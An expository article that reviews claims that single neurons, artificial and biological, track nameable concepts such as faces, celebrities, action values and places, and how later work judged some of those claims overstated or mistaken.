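# Do neurons track meaningful concepts? Claimed examples that were later judged mistaken

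## What it means for a neuron to track a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many small arithmetic units, called neurons, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Programmers don't choose what each neuron responds to. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, often millions of them, until the outputs are right often enough, and people have to work out afterwards what the individual neurons do. Researchers have often reported finding a neuron that stands for something a person can name, such as a face, a cat or the favourable tone of a review. Other researchers have re-examined some of those neurons and found the reports wrong, incomplete or overstated.

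Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that some methods for explaining networks to end users already assume that single neurons represent human concepts. If that assumption is false, the explanations they produce are faulty.

### Neurons, activations and directions

Take a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "tabby cat" and "fire engine". It receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces every negative sum with zero:

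$$a=\max(0,\; w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant that training also sets, and $a$ is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and the activations of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. "Unit" means the same as "neuron". (In most image networks a neuron applies the same weights at every position in the picture and so produces a grid of numbers. Researchers usually treat the whole grid as one unit and boil it down to one number, for instance the average.)

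A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as half of this neuron's activation plus a third of that one's, minus a little of another's. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on the others. A layer can represent a concept along a direction even when no single neuron tracks it, as happens when a network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition).

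A latent variable is a property of the input that is not given directly and has to be inferred. For example, no single pixel shows whether a photograph contains a face, so a network has to infer this from how thousands of pixel values relate to each other. In a product review, which reaches the network as a string of characters, sentiment is a latent variable, meaning whether the writer liked the product. "I expected to hate it and have now bought three" is a favourable review even though it contains the word "hate". A neuron tracks sentiment if its activation goes up when the writer approves and down when the writer complains, regardless of the wording. Radford and colleagues reported such a neuron in 2017.

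### The dispute as it stood in 2020

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as "an almost trivial fact", while many others were deeply sceptical and believed that "past cases of neurons that seemed to track meaningful latent variables were mistaken". The paper defines a meaningful feature as a neuron or direction that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", even if noisily or imperfectly, and most of the disagreement is about what counts as "genuinely" responding.

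Thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons had persuaded the group studying curve detectors that the typical neuron is understandable, or that in some cases some other direction is. Nearly everyone accepted that the early layers of image networks contain edge detectors, but scepticism began in higher layers, with neurons said to detect ears, cars and faces. Curve detectors fall somewhere between, so the group chose them as a test case and gathered seven kinds of evidence about them.

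For the sceptical side Olah and colleagues cited five works.

- Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered certain frequencies out of small photographs and pictures of house numbers, mildly enough that a person could still recognise the objects. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the standard kind of image network.) The accuracy of a trained network could differ by up to 28% between differently filtered versions of the test pictures, which they took as evidence that such networks pick up surface statistics more than abstract concepts.
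- Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagree. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network answered "Indian elephant". Where people picked either the shape or the texture, they went with the shape 95.9% of the time.
- Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that could only use small patches of an image. By the figures in Geirhos and colleagues, a version limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its first five guesses for 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, against 92.9% for an ordinary network.
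- Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks also rely on patterns that predict the category well and that people do not use.
- Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, switched off individual units and found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how far it responds to one class of inputs and not to others, was a poor guide to how much the network needed it.

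This support for "mistaken" is mostly indirect, because four of the five tested whole networks. A network that relies on texture when texture and shape conflict may still contain a unit that responds to wheels. Olah's group found its curve and dog-head detectors in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The same design chose texture over shape in 68.8% of the decisive cases in the elephant-skin experiment, and both findings can be true. The preference for texture also depends on the training images and is not built into the design of such networks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained another design, ResNet-50, on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

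Morcos and colleagues tested single units only for selectivity to the classes the network was trained to tell apart. They said that they had not measured selectivity for features, such as an ear or a curve, and that their result might not apply to it.

A sixth paper, by Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), comes closest to the accusation. It re-examined the sentiment neuron. Olah and colleagues cited it twice, once among studies of meaningful neurons and once as suggesting that seemingly interpretable neurons may be misunderstood. They also acknowledged that the disagreement was hard to pin down and only partly in print, and that many of the sceptical papers were more nuanced than their reputation. They thought part of the trouble was that people lacked clear terms to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector".

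### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this is a face neuron" may be making any of four claims.

In the weakest sense, a neuron tracks faces if it fires for them. A researcher can check this by comparing its activations on pictures with and without faces.

A second meaning is that the face causes the neuron to fire. Photographs of faces also tend to contain hair, skin, shoulders and a blurred background, and a neuron that responds to any of these will fire for most of the photographs too. To separate these possible causes, researchers have to vary one feature and keep the rest constant, for instance by drawing artificial faces without hair or photographing hair from behind.

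A third claim is that the neuron fires for little else. This can be false even when the other claims are true. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it as strongly as possible and got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of some subtle property that cats and cars share. The neuron does respond to the features of cat faces, but "cat-face neuron" is a bad name for it because it also responds to other things. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic.

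The fourth claim is that the network uses the neuron to process faces. A neuron could track faces perfectly even if no later part of the network used its output.

Freiesleben's definition of representation combines the first and fourth claims. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating that part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He complains that researchers often show something like the first claim but don't examine the fourth.

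A few standard measures can quantify these claims. Suppose a researcher shows a neuron 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a face, and counts the neuron as firing whenever its activation exceeds some threshold. It fires for 80 of the photographs with faces and 198 of the other 9,900.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (also called recall) | share of the concept's instances for which the unit fires | 80 of 100, or 80% |
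| False-alarm rate | share of inputs without the concept for which the unit fires | 198 of 9,900, or 2% |
| Precision | share of the inputs that make the unit fire which contain the concept | 80 of 278, or about 29% |

The third figure means that when the neuron fires, the picture usually has no face in it, even though the neuron looks like a good face detector on the first two figures. This happens because faces are so rare in this collection that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

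The threshold matters just as much. Raising it until the neuron fires for only 20 faces and 2 other pictures increases precision to 91% but lowers the hit rate to 20%. A researcher who looks only at the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly is in effect using a very high threshold. Nearly all of those pictures will be faces, but they don't show how many faces the neuron missed or which pictures activate it moderately, and moderate activations may make up most of its firing.

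None of these measures tests the fourth claim. Researchers test it with ablation, which means removing the unit, or fixing its activation at one value for every input, and seeing how the network's output changes. Morcos and colleagues fixed it at zero. They also tried fixing units at their average activation, which did more damage, so the choice of value affects the result. To support the claim about faces, ablation has to make the network worse at faces in particular. If it makes the network worse at everything, the unit may just be generally important. A small effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information in several units, in which case removing any one of them changes little.

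### Five ways for the claim to fail

- The unit follows something that goes along with the concept. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, whose activations could be highly correlated although the two are importantly different. On ordinary photographs they may be nearly impossible to tell apart. On a picture of a fur coat they should come apart at once.
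- The unit misses most instances of the concept, or fires for much else. These are the problems of low hit rate and low precision, and a polysemantic neuron is an extreme case of the second.
- The pattern disappears on other data. A neuron's strongest activations may all be faces in one collection of photographs and something quite different in another, in which case the original report described the neuron and the collection together.
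- Random directions, or networks that nobody has trained, show the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, recalls that Szegedy and colleagues examined image networks in 2013 and found single neurons seemingly no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. An untrained network, with its weights still at their random starting values, serves as a similar control. If a test finds "face neurons" there too, finding them in the trained network is no evidence that training produced them.
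- The network does not depend on the unit. Its activations match the concept, but ablation leaves the network about as good at handling the concept as before.

Researchers who call an earlier claim mistaken may mean different things, some much more serious than others. If a neuron's hit rate is 60% and the original report implied nearly 100%, the claim was overstated, but the definition in *Zoom In* allows for noisy features. It is more serious if the neuron follows a correlate of the concept, because the name is then wrong, although a better name could still describe something real. If the pattern vanishes on new data, there may be nothing for any name to describe.

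The comparison with random directions can remove the reason for singling out a neuron even if every observation about that neuron is correct, because the layer may well represent the concept without storing it in any particular neuron.

How much a failed ablation test counts against a claim depends on the claim's purpose. Suppose faces cause a unit to fire, almost nothing else does, and removing the unit changes nothing. The unit is a meaningful feature under the definition that Olah and colleagues use, because it responds to a property that a person can state, but it does not represent faces under Freiesleben's definition.

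## Precedents in neuroscience: cells for people, values and places

Neuroscientists had been naming single brain cells after the things that make them fire for decades before anyone did the same with artificial neurons, and much of the debate about artificial neurons repeats the earlier one in neuroscience. A brain cell sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. An experimenter places a fine electrode beside the cell, shows the animal or patient something and counts the spikes. The spike count corresponds to an artificial neuron's activation. Brain cells are harder to study, though, because an experimenter may have only half an hour with a particular cell, and the same picture rarely produces the same count twice.

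### Edges: a finding that held, under a doubtful name

The celebrated success is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges. Gershman (2021), in *Just looking*, quotes their account. They had spent several hours on one cell without finding anything that changed its firing. Then the cell fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into its slot. It was responding to the faint, sharp shadow cast by the moving edge of the glass, not to the picture on the slide.

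Edges do make some cells in the visual cortex fire, and nobody has had to withdraw that finding, but it is less clear that "edge detector" is the right name for these cells. Hubel and Wiesel noticed that a cell may fire less when the edge extends beyond the patch of the visual field that the cell covers, which is odd behaviour for a simple edge detector. In 1999 Rao and Ballard trained a small artificial network to predict its visual input, and it developed both a preference for edges and a weaker response to long ones, though neither was built in. They proposed that the cells signal prediction errors, and that a long edge leaves little error to signal because it is easy to predict from its surroundings.

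Gershman also worries more generally that researchers find cells for edges and places because they already have those concepts. Experimenters commonly focus on the recorded cells they can interpret and set the rest aside, at least for a while. This matters for any estimate of how common meaningful cells are, because a percentage of the cells they kept can't be treated as a percentage of all cells.

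### The Jennifer Aniston cell

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that stands for only one person or thing, such as your grandmother. The idea is old and has had several names. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* lists William James's pontifical cells, Konorski's gnostic cells, Barlow's cardinal cells and Lettvin's grandmother cells.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, came closer to finding one than most people had expected. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a first session, the team showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals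 and objects, and noted which ones made a cell respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, place, animal or object that had made a cell respond, to test whether the cell's label held for new pictures. They counted firing as a response only if it exceeded the cell's resting level by five standard deviations.

They recorded 993 units, about two thirds of which were combined signals from several cells that the electrode could not separate. A total of 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and almost never fired otherwise. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, even those of her with Brad Pitt.

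For this comparison, the team calculated the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area is 0.5 for a cell whose responses don't distinguish the person from anything else, and 1 for a cell with some threshold that separates the two perfectly. The Aniston cell had an area of 1.00. As a control, the team repeated the calculation for the same cell with 99 random sets of seven pictures, and none gave as large an area. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this standard for a particular person, building, animal or object, with a median area of 0.94.

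A cell in another patient is better evidence that the cause was identity rather than a visual detail shared by the photographs. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not for Catwoman when somebody else wore the costume. A photograph and a written name share no hairstyle or facial feature. Eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name. According to a later review, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could tell from the firing of such cells which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person.

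Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that there is one cell per person. Some of the units had responded to more than one individual or object (8 of the 51, by their count), and the team had only had time to test a tiny sample of the things a person can recognise. Also, if a patient knew 20,000 things and each cell responded to exactly one of them, a set of about 90 pictures should activate fewer than one cell in 200. The team found far more than that, which suggests that each cell responds to many things.

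In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many. Let $a$ be the fraction of all recognisable things to which a cell responds. If the cell responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, the probability density for $a$ is

$$f(a)=(S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1%, which is 200 out of 20,000 things. So a cell can look exactly like a grandmother cell throughout a session and still respond to a couple of hundred things that weren't shown.

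They extended the formula to whole sessions, to include cells that had responded to nothing, and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. The mean estimate of $a$ was 0.54%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture activates about 5 million cells.

These figures are uncertain. Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raises the estimate to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues thought the true fraction was probably lower, because electrodes miss cells that stay silent and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well. They also said the cells might signal how recently the patient had encountered something, in which case each would respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of current items. Their model, which gives every cell the same $a$, does not fit the data perfectly.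 It predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, where they found about 8, although it gets the number of effective pictures roughly right (18 predicted, 16 found). Some cells are probably much less selective than others.

Suppose a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" has 100 triggers, and its owner meets them all equally often. Then only one in 100 of its bursts has anything to do with Aniston, even though every burst in the laboratory did. The name reflects how reliably the cell fires when she appears, but it is almost no guide to how much of the cell's firing in ordinary life is due to her. Little of this caution reached popular science. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, describes how popular science writers revived the idea with stories about the "Halle Berry neuron", although Quian Quiroga himself did not think the cells fitted the original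 notion.

### Cells for the value of an action

The concept cells turned out to be less exclusive than their nickname. A later dispute, about cells in the striatum, was over whether the reported cells existed at all. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that is involved in learning which actions pay off. In a typical experiment a rat or monkey chooses over and over between two actions, say left and right. Each brings a reward with some probability, and the experimenter changes the probabilities from one block of trials to the next. According to a popular theory the animal keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, called its action value, and updates it after every choice:

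$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(R-Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $R$ is 1 if a reward came and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\alpha=0.1$, a reward raises a value of 0.50 to 0.55. The value of the unchosen action doesn't change. Researchers fit this rule to the animal's choices, calculate both values for every trial and look for cells whose spike count rises or falls with exactly one of them. They had found such cells to be 12% to 40% of striatal cells, depending on how strict the test was, and most of the field considered action-value neurons established.

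Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the standard test finds such cells in similar numbers where there are none.

An action value changes slowly because each trial shifts it only slightly. A cell's firing rate also drifts over tens of trials, for instance because the animal gets tired or bored or has had enough juice. Suppose the rate falls during the first half of a session and recovers in the second. The value of going left may do the same because the experimenter changed the odds of reward halfway through. The two curves then match closely even though they are unrelated. Such chance matches are common because slow curves rise and fall only a few times in a session.

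The statistical test, however, treats each of the 170 or so trials as separate evidence. If the firing rate and the value on trial 50 are both almost the same as on trial 49, trial 50 adds very little. The test therefore underestimates how large a correlation can get by chance, and it counts correlations as significant when they are ordinary for two drifting curves. Running more trials doesn't fix this, and for a randomly drifting cell it raises the risk of a false positive, because a smaller correlation is then enough to reach significance.

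To see how much this matters, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 cells whose firing rates took a small random step on every trial, and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. They then did the same with real recordings, including some from experiments that involved no choices or values. With two tests at the 5% level, just under 10% of unrelated cells should pass by chance.

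| Cells | Real link to the action values? | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, built to follow one action value | yes | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | no | 42% |
| 89 cells from the motor cortex of a monkey | no | 36% |
| 39 cells from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | no | 23% |
| Basal ganglia cells from rats in a learning task, paired with simulated values | no | 43% |

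Nearly a quarter of the auditory cells recorded in anaesthetised rats passed the test for tracking the value of an action, although the rats were not choosing between actions. Two earlier studies had tried to correct for drift in firing rates, one by shuffling the spike counts within each block of trials and the other by including the cell's earlier spike counts in the analysis. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both corrections still let too many unrelated cells pass.

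They proposed comparing each cell's activity with the values from other sessions as well as its own. A real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session better, while a drifting cell should match both about equally well. In simulation, this test misclassified drifting cells only as often as expected by chance and still detected 29% of the true action-value neurons. They then applied it to recordings of 214 cells from the rats' basal ganglia, in which other researchers had reported action-value neurons. The usual regression classified 32% of the cells as action-value neurons, compared with 3.6% for the new test. The new test is less sensitive, but the simulation suggests that this can hardly explain such a large drop.

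Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second problem besides drift. An animal can learn without calculating values, by directly adjusting its probability of going left after each reward. They simulated such a learner, with cells whose firing followed this probability, and the standard method classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability of going left rises with the value of left and falls with the value of right, so these cells are correlated with both values. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. The method then classifies the cell as an action-value neuron, as if the nonsignificant result proved that there was no second correlation.

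*Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example of mistaking a correlate for the concept. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a cell that responds to colour looks like one that responds to ripeness.

Action-value neurons may still exist. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein said only that better experiments were needed to establish the claim. They re-examined just one set of recordings, from the lower part of the striatum and a neighbouring structure, because the raw data for the upper part were not public.

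### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own earlier recordings from eight areas of the rat brain and three of the monkey brain. They first simulated cells that had no value signal, with drift matched to that of their real cells. The ordinary test wrongly identified a little over 10% of these as value cells, where chance would give 5%. This excess was much smaller than the one Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found, which suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on how much the cells drift. Including each cell's spike counts from the previous three trials in the test brought the rate back to chance.

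They then applied four stricter tests to the rat recordings. The first was the comparison with other sessions, and the second replaced those sessions with simulated ones. The third and fourth kept the animal's real behaviour but used artificial spike records, which had the same mixture of slow and fast fluctuations as the real ones but with the timing scrambled. With each of the last three tests, they found significantly more action-value cells than expected by chance in seven of the eight areas. The exception was the dorsolateral striatum, which is part of the structure at issue. The comparison with other sessions gave somewhat lower numbers, though still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

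Shin and colleagues attributed the lower numbers to the regular blocks in their experiments. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in one session tended to rise and fall with those in another, or exactly opposite to them. A genuine action-value neuron would therefore also match values from other sessions, and the comparison would reject it. This is a fair point about experiments with regular blocks, but it doesn't show that the same problem produced the 3.6%, since those cells came from another laboratory's experiment.

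Shin and colleagues conceded more on the second half of the criticism than their title suggests. Many of the cells that followed one action value also followed the sum of the two values or the difference between them. The share of action-value cells that responded to an action value alone ranged from zero to 23%, depending on the area. In five of the eight rat areas, signals for the sum and the difference were stronger than signals for the value of a single action. They concluded that most areas contain cells with every mixture of these quantities.

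So value signals that drift cannot explain seem to exist in many parts of the brain. The case for a distinct type of cell that represents the value of one action is much weaker. Studies still report action-value signals, including *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a 2025 study of 5,109 striatal units in mice.

Units in a trained artificial network don't drift in this way, because the same input gives the same activation every time. But it is still a mistake to treat successive activations as independent when the inputs come in a meaningful order. Neighbouring words in a product review, for example, share a topic and a tone, so 10,000 words from 50 reviews are much closer to 50 independent observations than to 10,000.

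### Place cells in networks that have no map

Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular spot. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky described these place cells in 1971. Researchers later found head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way, border cells, which fire near walls, and grid cells, which fire at points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists believe these cells are parts of a navigation system.

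Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested whether cells like these would appear in a system unrelated to navigation. They moved a simulated agent around a virtual room and fed its view to object-recognition networks. Many units looked like place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, even in untrained networks. A plausible reason is that the view changes smoothly as the agent moves and turns, so almost any unit that responds to a visual pattern will be more active in some places than in others.

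They also used a simple decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the units' activations, to work out the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. The decoder could still recover this information from the remaining units after they removed those with the strongest place, border or head-direction tuning. The share of such "spatial" units in a layer had no clear relation to how much spatial information the layer held.

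*eLife* published the study with three reviews and a first response from Luo and colleagues. One reviewer objected that most of the units depended on heading as well as position, so a "border cell" was more like a unit that responded to the view of a wall from a certain angle. Border cells in the brain keep firing when the wall's appearance changes. The networks' example place cells were also more weakly tuned than real ones. Another reviewer noted that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a network that receives only images would have nothing to respond to.

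The reviewers also thought that the ablation result showed less than the title claimed, since one would expect a decoder to recover position from many weakly tuned units. A stronger test would be to remove the tuned units from a network that has to navigate and see whether it still can. Luo and colleagues replied that their networks were meant as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims to have found a new type of spatial cell should present evidence that this null hypothesis can't explain.

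That seems right, and the demand is useful. But a control counts against a finding only if the finding turns out no better than the control. In the work on action values, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein ran the published methods on unrelated cells, got numbers comparable to those reported for the striatum, and then reanalysed one of the original data sets with a better test. In the study that the reviewers read, Luo and colleagues had not yet compared their units with recorded place cells in this way.

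As one of the reviewers pointed out, no grid cells appear in the study, so the control provides no evidence about them. Grid-like units do appear in other artificial networks. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* summarises the usual account, in which networks trained on path integration (tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements) develop grid-like units, and networks trained to reproduce sensory input develop place-like ones.

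The simulations show that path integration can be enough to produce the grid-cell pattern in a network with a certain design and settings. Some other task or some detail of the design might produce it as well, so the simulations don't establish that grid cells exist in the brain because the brain has to do path integration. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, raised the issue in their subtitle, "If grid cells are the answer, is path integration the question?" To find out whether the pattern depends on the task or the design, modellers have to vary the two separately.

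## 2012 to 2017: face and cat units, and whether single units are special

### A face unit from unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford cited the Jennifer Aniston recordings and asked whether an artificial network could develop something like a grandmother cell for faces without labels showing which pictures contained a face. They presented the work at a conference in 2012.

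They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. Training also penalised activity, so that only some groups of units would respond to any one picture. Faces were a small part of the training data. A standard face detector found them in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches cut from the frames.

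To look for a face unit afterwards, they put together 37,000 test pictures. Of these, 13,026 were faces from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the rest were distractors drawn at random from ImageNet. For each neuron $k$ they found the lowest and highest activation, placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds $t$ between them, and calculated

$$\text{accuracy}(k,t)=\frac{\text{faces with }a_k>t\;+\;\text{distractors with }a_k\le t}{37{,}000}$$

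They kept each neuron's best threshold and reported the best neuron in the network. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces, using test sets with the same proportion of positive examples.

| What sorts the pictures | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
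| Best unit in the first layer after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 simple templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

(A template here is a patch from the training pictures, and its score for a test picture is how closely the two match.)

An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,800 mistakes, roughly half the 13,026 that answering "no" every time would produce. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed faces from false alarms. If every mistake was a missed face, the hit rate was 48%, and if every mistake was a false alarm, the unit fired for 28% of the distractors. The mistakes were presumably a mix. For example, a hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 17.4% would also give 81.7%. In a collection where only 3% of the pictures contained faces, a unit with those rates would be right about one time in eight when it fired.

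Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the same pictures they used to report its accuracy, which favours units that scored well by chance. This probably matters little. With 37,000 pictures, chance shifts a unit's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, so even the largest chance gain among a great many units would be only about one point. The untrained network's best unit was also chosen this way, and it reached only 67%.

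The choice of pictures is a bigger problem. All the faces came from one collection and all the distractors from another, so the search would have picked out any unit that could tell the two collections apart, whether by faces, by hair and shoulders, or by a single large object in the middle of the frame. The result for bodies partly answers this worry, because those pictures and their distractors came from the same benchmark and the best unit still beat the best template by almost nine points. But people in photographs also have clothes and an upright outline, and the test did not separate these from bodies.

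In a more informative control, the team removed every training picture in which the standard detector found a face and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. The unit's performance therefore depended on training pictures with faces in them, but it could still have learned to respond to heads or hair, because removing those pictures also removed most of the heads and hair.

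Le and colleagues also examined the 48 test pictures that activated the unit most strongly, and used optimization to create an image that would activate it as strongly as possible, a technique now known as feature visualization. They took both as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of faces. The 48 pictures are equivalent to less than 0.4% of the faces in the test set, so they are weak evidence of how the unit responded to the rest. In another test, the unit's response persisted when the team shifted, resized and rotated a handful of faces. This shows that the unit tolerates changes to a face, but showing that it needs a face to respond would require tests with pictures of other round or hairy things.

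On this evidence, "face-sensitive neuron", which Le and colleagues use at one point, is a better description than "face detector", which they use more often. Something in the trained network responds to faces, or to what comes with them, much more than anything in the untrained network does. But they never tested combinations of neurons, so the evidence doesn't show that it had to be a single neuron.

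### The challenge from random directions

Szegedy and colleagues made that comparison in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. At the time, researchers commonly interpreted a unit by collecting the pictures that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer gives for picture $x$, and $I$ a set of pictures. The usual rule for neuron $i$ selects

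$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\;\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a one in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, and the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This picks the picture with the highest activation for neuron $i$. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced $e_i$ with a list $v$ of random weights:

$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\;\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$$

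For a layer of three neurons with activations (2, 0, 5), the first rule gives the third neuron a score of 5, while the second, with weights (0.6, −0.5, 0.6), gives a score of 4.2. The top pictures for the second score looked as coherent as those for single neurons, even though that score mixes all the neurons and there seems to be no reason for its top pictures to have anything in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that the individual neurons are not special.

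If this is true in general, it removes the reason for studying single neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 neuron directions and infinitely many others. Suppose one researcher labels all 256 neurons "white flowers", "dogs' heads" and so on. Another could choose 256 random directions at right angles to each other, describe the same activations without losing information, and produce an equally convincing list of labels. Neither list would show how the network divides up its computation.

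*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* presents the result as a vindication of parallel distributed processing, an older view that a network spreads each concept over many units. According to the notes, the network had no "white flower" cell, just as the brain has no grandmother cells. But Ryan Tibshirani, an audience member at the talk, wondered whether the neurons' pictures might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions, a difference that a quick look at the top pictures could easily miss.

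Random directions can give coherent top pictures without detecting anything, because pictures that look alike tend to produce similar activations. If a photograph of a white flower happens to score highest in a random direction, other white flowers will probably score nearly as high and fill the top of the list, even though hundreds more might score no higher than pictures of trucks. The result is therefore a strong objection to judging neurons by their top pictures, but a weaker one to the idea that neurons are special. Random directions came up again in later research on BERT, a language model.

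### Why a neuron's own direction might matter

Whether neurons can be special depends on how the layer is built. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start with a network that has two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no activation function, the simple function that a neuron normally applies to its sum. For any rotation $O$ of the middle layer,

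$$W_2W_1x=(W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x$$

The rotated network has different neurons in the middle but gives the same output for every input, so nothing in training favors one set of neurons over another. Any meaning found in a single neuron would therefore be an accident.

An activation function changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have sums 1 and −1, the function from earlier that replaces negative numbers with zero (researchers call it ReLU) turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the sums become about 1.41 and 0. ReLU doesn't change these, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which means the rotated network has computed something different.

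Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes a layer can absorb. They asked for which invertible transformations $A$ there is another transformation $B$ that gives the same result when applied after the activation function $\sigma$:

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every list of sums } z$$

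For ReLU, the only transformations allowed are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number, so two neurons can never be mixed.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the neuron directions a privileged basis when something in the design singles them out like this. They stress that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, since superposition can prevent it. They argue that in a layer without a privileged basis, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable. For example, word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, have directions for properties such as gender, but their individual entries are arbitrary.

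Experiments support the idea that activation functions make neuron directions matter. Brown and colleagues took an image network with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before the activation function, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything after it. Retraining did not restore the lost accuracy. When they did this to one layer after another, error increased about as much as if they had never trained those layers.

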